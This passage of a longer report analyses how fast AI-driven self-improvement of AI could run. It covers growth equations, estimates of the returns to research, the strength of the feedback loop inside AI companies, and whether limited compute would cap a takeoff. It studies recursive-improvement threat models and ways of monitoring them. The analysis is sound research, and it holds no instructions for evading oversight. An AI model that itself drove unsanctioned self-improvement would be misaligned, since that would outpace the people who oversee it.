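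That is why the arguments about rates have held up better in 2026 than the arguments about abilities. Narayanan now says explicitly that AI agents' current weaknesses in creativity and judgement may soon disappear. His case doesn't depend on those weaknesses, and Thorstad's never did.

But abilities and rates aren't entirely separate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably the better part of a decade away, but that AI's progress in areas where answers are easy to check convinced him it would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. If he is right, the size of the research workforce would suddenly stop depending on how many people companies can hire. Every rate that Naam and Thorstad cite comes from a time when it still depended on hiring.

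## How strong the feedback must be: the growth equations

Economists' growth equations can help answer whether a workforce of AI copies could outrun the rising difficulty of research. The equations need little more than school algebra, and they show where steady progress would become runaway growth. They also show that a small change in the assumptions can reverse the answer.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

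Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of chips can do with it. Many recent models of self-improvement come down to one equation, which Ord takes as a starting point:

Speed at which *A* rises = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

Here *k* is a constant that sets the initial speed, and *r* is an elasticity, meaning that if *A* rises by 1%, the speed rises by about *r*%.

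If *r* is 1, software that is twice as good improves twice as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement but happens at twice the speed, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential.

If *r* is 1.2, software that is twice as good improves about 2.3 times as fast, because 2<sup>1.2</sup> is about 2.3. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes 2 ÷ 2.3, or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes about three and a half and the third about three. Because the times shrink by a constant ratio, even infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. That total is the first time divided by one minus the ratio, or 4 ÷ (1 − 0.87), which is about 31 months. The model therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, which is what singular growth means.

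If *r* is 0.8, software that is twice as good improves about 1.74 times as fast, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Progress never stops, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. At *r* = ½, *A* grows with the square of time, and at *r* = 0 it rises in a straight line.

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If the first doubling takes four months in each case, the three exponents lead to very different outcomes.

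| Exponent | First ten doublings | Next ten | Ten after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 6.7 years | 27 years | 108 years |
| *r* = 1 | 3.3 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| *r* = 1.2 | 1.9 years | 6 months | 6 weeks |

But the three cases are hard to tell apart at the start. The first three doublings take about ten and a half months at 1.2, twelve months at 1 and fourteen months at 0.8. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect differences that small reliably.

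### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent depends on two features of research, which the economist Charles Jones combined in an equation in 1995:

Speed at which *A* rises = *δ* × *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup>

*L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each one is. The exponent *λ* (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If it were 1, doubling the researchers would double progress, but at 0.7 it multiplies progress by only about 1.6. The exponent *β* (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. At 0, the same team could keep improving the software by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies that percentage by about 0.7.

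If the number of researchers stays fixed, the exponent on *A* is 1 − *β*, which is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find. A fixed team therefore can't even sustain exponential growth. Jones argued that technology has grown exponentially anyway because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

Full automation would let better software supply the researchers directly, so the amount of AI labour is compute, *C*, times efficiency:

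*L* = *C* × *A*

Putting this into Jones's equation adds *λ* to the exponent:

Speed at which *A* rises = *δ* × *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>1+*λ*−*β*</sup>

If compute is constant, this reduces to the first equation, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. If *β* is 0.9 instead, *r* is 0.8. Progress accelerates exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, when the extra copies add more than the growing difficulty takes away.

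Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms make AI models more capable and that more capable models contribute more to research, but not that AI labour rises in step with efficiency. The strength of this path from algorithms to research is the product of the elasticities along it, so a low elasticity at any step weakens the whole path. They then add the direct effect of existing discoveries on the search for new ones, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1.

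Cunningham and colleagues also warn that these elasticities can change as the software improves. Suppose half of the compute for a training run goes into a process that AI can improve, and half into one it can't. Even if AI cut the first half to nothing, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Progress might accelerate while the first half was shrinking and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt". They think something like this is likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

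The derivation is also limited because it counts researchers but ignores how clever they are. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as roughly a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent and would presumably do whichever helped most. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less sure that this is a lower bound. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact, so intelligence could matter far more than numbers. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case past research has produced less of it than the efficiency figures suggest.

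### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers use the letter *r* for two different numbers, which makes their estimates easy to misread. One is the exponent in the growth equation, which is what *r* always means here. The other, used by Eth and Davidson in their Forethought analysis, is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. This second number is usually called the returns to research, and in Jones's terms it is *λ* ÷ *β*.

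The returns and the exponent both equal 1 when *λ* equals *β*, so either one shows whether progress speeds up, but a given value implies a different speed for each. If the returns are 3 and there is no duplicated effort, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. Mistakenly using 3 as the exponent would give 25%.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI.

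| Field | Estimated returns to research |
|---|---|
| Recognising images | 1.4 (plausibly 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very roughly |

The last estimate shows how rough this work can be. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while American programming employment and the number of computer science degrees grew about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an estimate of 4, which is valid only if jobs and degrees are a fair measure of research on algorithms.

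Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, then adjust upwards because improvements made after the main training run might double the returns, and abilities that earlier models lacked might double them again. Their best guess is 1 to 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips. These adjustments are about as large as the differences they are meant to resolve, so the final range is mostly a matter of judgement.

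Ho and Whitfill's newer estimates cover image recognition, learning by trial and error, and language models, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold, while the other two intervals extend below it, to 0.7 and 0.4.

Ho and Whitfill stress that these figures rest on weak data. They measure research effort by counting papers in each field, but ideas cross between fields. Language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work on images, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind them. For output, they have only an average rate of improvement and must assume it was constant.

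They also estimate the returns with a different method, using OpenAI's compute spending, which grew about 3.7-fold a year, and its staff, which grew about 2.3-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year, so the returns are just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 from similar data. Ho and Whitfill add that if the supply of chips for experiments stopped growing, and two-thirds of research depended on them, only the remaining third of the effort would benefit from extra AI labour. That would cut all their estimates to a third of their value, putting every one below 1. This correction assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, and whether it can is one of the main open questions about compute.

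### Why the same returns can give different speeds

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to project that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They average the figures across the three fields and get a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, so the exponent is 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace becomes ten times faster after eight or nine doublings, or about 17 months.

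This *λ* is suspiciously high. Duplicated effort should keep it at 1 or below, but at 1.40, twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress. Larger fields may benefit from more specialisation, or the papers may be a poor measure of effort. The projection is quite sensitive to *λ*, even if the returns stay the same.

| *λ* | *β* | Returns (*λ* ÷ *β*) | Exponent *r* | Time until progress is ten times faster |
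|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 44 months |

In the first row, the returns and the exponent match only because *β* happens to be almost exactly 1. The bottom row is still a runaway in the model, but it would give governments more than twice as long to react. To predict the speed, forecasters therefore need to know both the returns and how badly workers in a very large workforce would hinder one another.

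Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation where research and its results grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion could multiply the research workforce a thousandfold in a year. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel, so it implies that a large enough workforce would produce any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

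Chan and colleagues' projection is conservative in one respect, because it starts at today's speed. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect software progress to jump to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace as soon as AI takes over the research, before any feedback. Their middle estimate is eight times. Their estimates of the returns, adjusted for the limited supply of compute and for AI getting smarter, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2. They conclude that progress would probably keep accelerating after the initial jump, and put the chance of this at about 60%.

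The estimates make acceleration after full automation plausible but don't establish it. Most central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1, and the correction for compute could by itself move all of Ho and Whitfill's central values from one side of 1 to the other.

### Why a loop with steps is slower

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real self-improvement happens in steps, because a company develops and trains a model before using it to work on a successor. Ord's main result is that these steps make singular growth much harder to reach.

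Suppose each generation of AI takes six months and raises *A* by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, *A* goes to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After three years it passes ten trillion, but it is still finite. If *A* instead grows continuously under the same rule, it reaches infinity after six months, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

If every step takes at least some minimum time, growth can't reach infinity by any given date, whatever rule sets the size of the gains. Only a finite number of steps fit in before that date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, the length of each step, shrinks towards zero.

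The generation times must also shrink fast enough. If the first generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If the generations instead take twelve months divided by one, two, three and so on, their times still shrink towards zero, but the total has no upper limit. A thousand generations take seven and a half years, and a million take more than fourteen. Ord calls the requirement that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about endlessly dividing a journey.

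Singular growth also requires the gains to add up without limit, which is a much easier condition to meet. The gains can even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. Gains that halve each time, as in the series of machines that never reaches a score of 120, shrink too fast. But if the gains were ten points, then a half of ten, a third of ten, a quarter of ten and so on, the scores would eventually pass any level.

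Ord proves that a stepwise loop reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if it meets both conditions. Enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, so the difference between generation time and doubling time matters. If each six-month generation multiplies *A* by more than the last one did, the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but each generation still takes six months and singular growth remains impossible.

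Even smooth equations allow growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. This can happen, for example, if each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Such cases occupy a narrow band between exponential and singular growth in smooth equations, but Ord finds that they are the normal result in loops with steps whenever the gains grow fast enough and the generation time can't shrink to zero.

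*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds a similar limit on speed using a different model, which follows a small improvement through successive development cycles. If each six-month cycle makes the improvement 1.5 times as large, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year. More researchers or compute can bring development closer to that maximum, but only shorter cycles or stronger feedback can raise it.

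### Solomonoff's example, with a floor

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple way to meet both of Ord's conditions. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AIs take over the research behind this and run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

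Nobody should expect this to happen, because faster chips have needed ever more researchers and money, and factories can't switch to a new design within hours. To see the effect of a minimum generation time, suppose no generation can take less than a month, however fast the researchers think.

| Time since the start | Speed in Solomonoff's example | Speed with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times the original | 2 times the original |
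| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3 years and 9 months | 16 times | 16 times |
| 4 years | Infinite | 64 times |
| 5 years | – | About 260,000 times |
| 6 years | – | About 1.1 billion times |

The minimum makes no difference for almost four years. The fifth doubling takes six weeks, and from then on each doubling takes a month. Growth becomes exponential, but twelve doublings a year still multiply the speed by about 4,000. Two years after the original model broke down, the computers would be about a billion times as fast as at the start.

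Growth eventually becomes exponential only because each generation still doubles the speed. If the gains per generation also rose, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach infinity in a finite time. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth would eventually become linear.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely. AI can sometimes improve the software around a model within seconds, for instance by rewriting its instructions and tools. But these improvements affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and they would probably run out if the model itself stayed the same. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Faster researchers could greatly shorten many of these times, but each is likely to have a minimum. Ord's theorem proves that singular growth requires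 a generation time that shrinks towards zero, but the view that it can't shrink that far is a judgement about engineering.

### Phases and ceilings

If there is a minimum generation time, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. The first is the exponential progress that human researchers produce. As AI takes over their work, the generation time falls from human speed towards machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress slows as the software nears a ceiling.

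The accelerating phase would therefore be temporary. An equation that predicts infinity could still describe that phase well, much as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish until they run short of food.

An intelligence explosion need not end in something close to omniscience, because several limits could stop it sooner. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn some facts, and couldn't predict everything about a chaotic system such as the weather. The best possible silicon chip might fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network might make poor use of that chip. Training data might lack information about some subjects. Ord adds that progress could also stall well below all of these limits because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

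Davidson and Houlden build a ceiling into their model by making the returns to research fall with each doubling of software efficiency until they reach zero. They guess that the first AI able to automate all AI research could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before reaching that ceiling. If efficiency doubled every month, reaching the lower limit would take about 20 months and reaching the upper one nearly four and a half years. The guess relies partly on how much less training people seem to need than AI systems do, and they call it a "massive remaining uncertainty".

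### Dangerous speeds that never reach infinity

Some measures could reach infinity without anything dramatic happening, so infinity isn't necessarily where the danger starts. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one task out of ten, later in one out of a hundred, and finally in none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the share of tasks it gets right has only risen from 90% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete works somewhat like this. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

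Progress could also be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster once and the pace then stayed there, each year would bring what would otherwise have taken a decade. A safety team that used to have a year to study a new kind of model would have about five weeks. A company three months behind its strongest competitor would trail by what used to be two and a half years of progress, so small leads could become decisive.

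In simulations that hold compute fixed, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. For scale, three years of recent progress separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. They estimate that thirty years of progress in one year would require software to become 10<sup>30</sup> times more efficient. That is far above even their highest ceiling, so they rule it out unless someone finds a radically different approach to AI. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the guesses that go into them, but the main point, that a finite acceleration could still be large, doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

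The equations are less useful for detecting a takeoff than they seem. Measuring an exponent above 1 over a short period would be some evidence of acceleration, but it wouldn't show how long that would last. An exponent below 1 wouldn't rule out a later change. Generation time should be easier to observe, since companies know when they start training a model and when they put it to work. Ord suggests governments could require them to report it, both for the main training run and for the later stage in which models learn from problems with checkable answers.

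## How strong the feedback is now, and whether compute limits it

The growth equations show where acceleration would begin, but not how close AI companies are to that point. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the gap in September 2026, and their figures imply that the feedback loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, who uses the same model, thinks it would have to be five to ten times stronger. They disagree mostly about how much AI already adds to research inside the leading companies, which have published very little about it.

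### Three numbers for one turn of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three elasticities, one for each link between algorithms, AI capability and research effort. If a company adds no staff and no chips, its progress speeds up when

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

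The estimated return to research is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year, and the staff and experimental compute used to improve it had been growing at roughly the same rate. On these figures, a company has to double its research effort each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same pace.

The last of the three numbers, about 6.5, relates training compute to capability, which Cunningham and colleagues measure with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. Across many models, 1% more training compute went with about 0.065 more points. They assume that a better algorithm helps as much as the extra compute it replaces, so doubling efficiency would add about 4.5 points.

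They found almost no evidence for the middle number, how much each extra ECI point adds to research effort, so they calculated the value needed to reach the threshold. It is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

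Their guess at the real figure is about 9% per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to roughly the same fourfold increase.

If efficiency doubles, the next model scores 4.5 points higher. At 9% more research effort per point, that compounds to about 47%. Research effort would have to double to keep up the pace, so with this feedback alone, the next doubling would take longer than the last. Progress hasn't slowed because the companies also keep hiring people and buying chips. At 15% per point, research effort would nearly double without the extra people and chips.

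Multiplying 1, 0.09 and 6.5 gives a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues expect the 0.09 to keep rising, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 made far more difference to research than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which made almost none.

### How far off the numbers could be

The return to research is uncertain, even though it looks like the most reliable of the three because it is just one growth rate divided by another. Estimates of one of those rates, the growth in algorithmic efficiency, range from threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on how much of the training process they cover. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold growth for the whole process. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7% a point. The 9% estimate would then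 be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

An error in the growth of research effort could instead lower the estimated return to research. Cunningham and colleagues left out the growth in inference compute, the compute companies use to run models, because they thought it was still a small part of research spending. They also cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. If it is now large, research effort has been growing faster than they assumed, and the return is below 1.

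Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 figure their best-measured input. ECI scores have risen steadily with each doubling of compute, over a very wide range of model sizes. However, little is publicly known about the training compute of models released since 2024. The figure also applies to the feedback loop only if better algorithms have the same effect as extra chips, an assumption that matters a great deal for the argument about compute.

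The 9% is the least reliable number. It uses the staff's own estimate of their productivity without adjustment, though Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also combines one model's 16-point gain with a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

People seem to find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

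Experiments are better evidence in principle, but they have become difficult to run. In August 2025, METR started a trial comparing developers working with and without AI (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers may well be the ones who benefit most from it, so METR thinks the trial probably underestimates the speed-up and considers the data unreliable.

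### Why Naam's shortfall is larger

Naam's estimate implies a product of 0.1 to 0.2, compared with just under 0.6 for Cunningham and colleagues. Changing the middle number alone could account for the difference.

One reason to lower this estimate is that staff time is only part of research effort. If AI makes staff four times as productive but experiments still need as many chips as before, research as a whole becomes less than four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this, but their 9% figure doesn't account for it. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If staff time is also a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises the total by only about 60%.

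Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the middle number without surveying people about their productivity. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies. If running AI accounts for 10% of research spending, 15–30% more copies would add only 1.5–3% to research effort. The loop would then be five to ten times too weak, which matches Naam's range. The 10% is illustrative because no company has published the real share, and other combinations of inputs would give the same range.

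| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Product of the three numbers | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes staff four times as productive, and research effort rises just as much | 9% | 0.6 | 1.7 times |
| The same, but staff time is half of research effort | 4.4% | 0.3 | 3.5 times |
| The same, but staff time is a third of research effort | 2.9% | 0.2 | 5 times |
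| Running AI is 10% of research spending, and a point is worth 15–30% more copies | 1.5–3% | 0.1–0.2 | 5 to 10 times |

The first row is the hardest to defend, because it uses a productivity figure that is probably too high and applies it to all research. The correction for staff time is well founded, though the exact share is uncertain. With that correction alone, the shortfall is closer to Naam's estimate than to 1.7.

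One problem with the last row is that its 15–30% figure combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Another is that the method assumes companies already spend the right amount on each input. If AI agents have recently become much more useful and budgets haven't adjusted, the spending share will understate what the agents contribute.

But extra copies may be worth less than the method implies. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human work on the same problem cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements for less, but had almost stopped finding new ones after spending a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one narrow problem, so it doesn't show that agents always run out of ideas so early.

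Up to mid-2026, therefore, the feedback loop seems more likely to have been several times too weak than nearly strong enough. The main reason for doubt is that the return to research may be higher than the table assumes. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, every shortfall in the table is about half as large, and the first one disappears.

### What has changed since the calibration

All of these figures are averages over a period in which AI went from helping little with research to helping a lot. A takeoff depends on how much the next point adds, which could be far more than the average.

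Spending on AI agents has grown quickly. According to Patel, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by coding agent use went from about $1,000 a day each at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day is $1.75 million a year per researcher. If the rest of the staff start using agents this much, running AI will soon account for much more than 10% of research spending.

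Cotra estimates AI's contribution from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. Part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments isn't growing any faster than before, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

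Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure. The agreement makes the staff's reports look more believable, but it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing the second assumption.

A rise from four times to twelve would triple staff productivity. If research effort also tripled, and the models behind the rise improved by less than about seven ECI points, each point raised research effort by more than the 15% the loop needs. If staff time is only half of research effort, that limit falls to about three and a half points. So even if the loop was several times too weak on average, it could be close to the threshold now. Two informal surveys can't establish that, but they are a good reason not to treat Naam's figure as a safety margin.

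### Substitutes and complements

Whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop a runaway depends on whether labour and compute are what economists call substitutes or complements.

Gas and electricity are substitutes in a house with both a gas boiler and electric heaters, because the house can stay warm on less gas by using more electricity. Cars and drivers are complements in a taxi company. A company with ten cars can hire extra drivers for the night shift, but once every car is on the road day and night, another driver adds nothing.

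In AI research, extra labour could either substitute for compute or be held back by a lack of it. Suppose a company has enough chips for ten large experiments a month and gets a thousand times as many researchers. They might study each idea so carefully beforehand that they learn as much from ten experiments as the company used to learn from hundreds. Or they might produce thousands of good ideas but still have only ten experiments a month to test them.

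Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, here labour, can replace another, here compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort would rise if only labour increased. The figures come from a standard formula, with labour and compute given equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour |
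|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (good substitutes) | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | No change | No change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort can never more than double, however many copies a company runs. If compute mattered less, with only a tenth of the weight, research effort could rise almost tenfold before the shortage of chips stopped it. So if compute and research labor are complements, a runaway would be impossible on a fixed stock of chips, but a large one-off jump would still be possible.

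### One dataset, two opposite answers

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Both later worked on the model that Cunningham and colleagues published. Whitfill and Wu's paper uses 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

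Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate how easily compute can replace labour. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on compute, they were using it to replace labour. Whitfill and Wu found that this share rose, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

But frontier models were also growing, so a test at close to full size needed more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Compute was getting cheaper, but each of these experiments was getting more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as if extra researchers couldn't replace them. The new estimate of the elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative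 values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

If labour and compute are substitutes, a large enough AI workforce could keep progress accelerating even as ideas get harder to find. If they are complements, progress could run away on a fixed stock of chips only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed team of humans could also have started a runaway. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

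The simpler version uses better data, but taking the size of frontier models into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the simpler version were correct.

The data are also too poor to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with one part for research to every three for training. They applied that ratio to every company and every year, so the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

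Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if it were equally wrong every year. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio stayed constant, and a large change could undermine both estimates.

The staff figures include people who don't do research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and websites where employees report their pay. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using. Even perfect records would not show what happens when AI does much of the research or a workforce grows a thousandfold on a fixed stock of chips, because AI did hardly any of the research in those years and no company's workforce grew that way.

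### Could researchers get by with smaller experiments?

Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones, but Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the compute bottleneck if the small experiments have to grow with the frontier model. If useful tests always need a thousandth of the frontier model's compute, a model that uses ten times more compute needs tests that use ten times more too. The tests use less compute than full-scale experiments at every stage, but removing the bottleneck would require researchers to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. Automated researchers might manage this, since it is itself a research problem, but no one knows how much they could improve these predictions.

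More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this has a similar limit. If efficiency doubles, a company that could run ten tests of last year's best model can now run twenty with the same compute. The same software also makes the new frontier model better, so if the company has to test ideas on models that good, it can still run only ten tests. The extra tests help only if results from weaker models still apply to stronger ones.

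Some evidence suggests that results from small experiments often don't carry over to large models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements in algorithms raised efficiency about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold for small models. A method that works well only in a large model may look useless in a small test.

This would weaken the self-improvement loop even if experiments were free. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute and capability is

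min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Here the smaller of *A* and *T* limits capability. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms tenfold then changes nothing, because *T* is still 100. Capability rises only when the company gets more compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, the figure of 6.5 would fall to zero as soon as the supply of chips stopped growing, and automated researchers could keep inventing better methods without producing a better model.

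The companies may have found mainly improvements that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year and looked for ways to use them. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for methods that work in small training runs, as university researchers already do. We can't tell from past progress how many such methods exist, because the companies with the most talent and money had little reason to look for them.

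More recent evidence comes from METR's work at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the doubled pace, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If labour and compute were close to perfect complements, extra AI labour could hardly have made that much difference. But Anthropic's supply of chips wasn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so METR's finding doesn't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

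A complete halt is unlikely, because better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips, but growth could still slow. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour and compute are strong complements, the supply of chips will largely determine how fast AI can improve, and governments could slow a takeoff by restricting that supply. If they are good substitutes, a company could start runaway improvement with the chips it already has.

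### What the companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the information that would narrow these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could share, including:

- **Training compute for each new model since 2024.** With results from models of several sizes, this would show how fast algorithms are improving and whether the improvements work only at large scale.
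- **Yearly research spending, divided between staff, experiments and running AI.** This would replace the guesses behind the last row of the shortfall table, and would give a better estimate of how fast research effort is growing.
- **The number of researchers and engineers, by seniority.** Outsiders currently have to use total headcount, which includes sales and support staff.
- **The share of technical advances that AI produced.** Ideally, companies would also report how much progress they get for each dollar they spend on people, on AI agents and on the two working together.
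- **Managers' estimates of how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.** If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, they are complements.

Some of this is commercially sensitive. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, it said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. Annual totals would reveal less than details of particular methods, and an outside evaluator could check the totals.

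More access to the evidence won't necessarily produce agreement, because METR found that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

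Experiments inside the companies would be more informative than surveys. A company could randomly assign some teams more AI labour and others more compute, then compare their progress to test directly whether one can replace the other. It could also give half of its teams a new model a few weeks before the rest. This would measure how much research gains from a slightly better model, which Cunningham and colleagues couldn't find a figure for. It would also avoid the problem that spoiled METR's trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.

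## How much AI research AI can already do, and whether progress has sped up

AI companies haven't published experiments that measure the feedback loop directly, but in 2026 they began to release figures on how much of their research AI does. Outside researchers have also tested whether agents can carry out a whole research project without help. Both kinds of evidence suggest that AI can do most of the engineering and run most experiments, but still needs people to decide what is worth doing.

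### What the companies count

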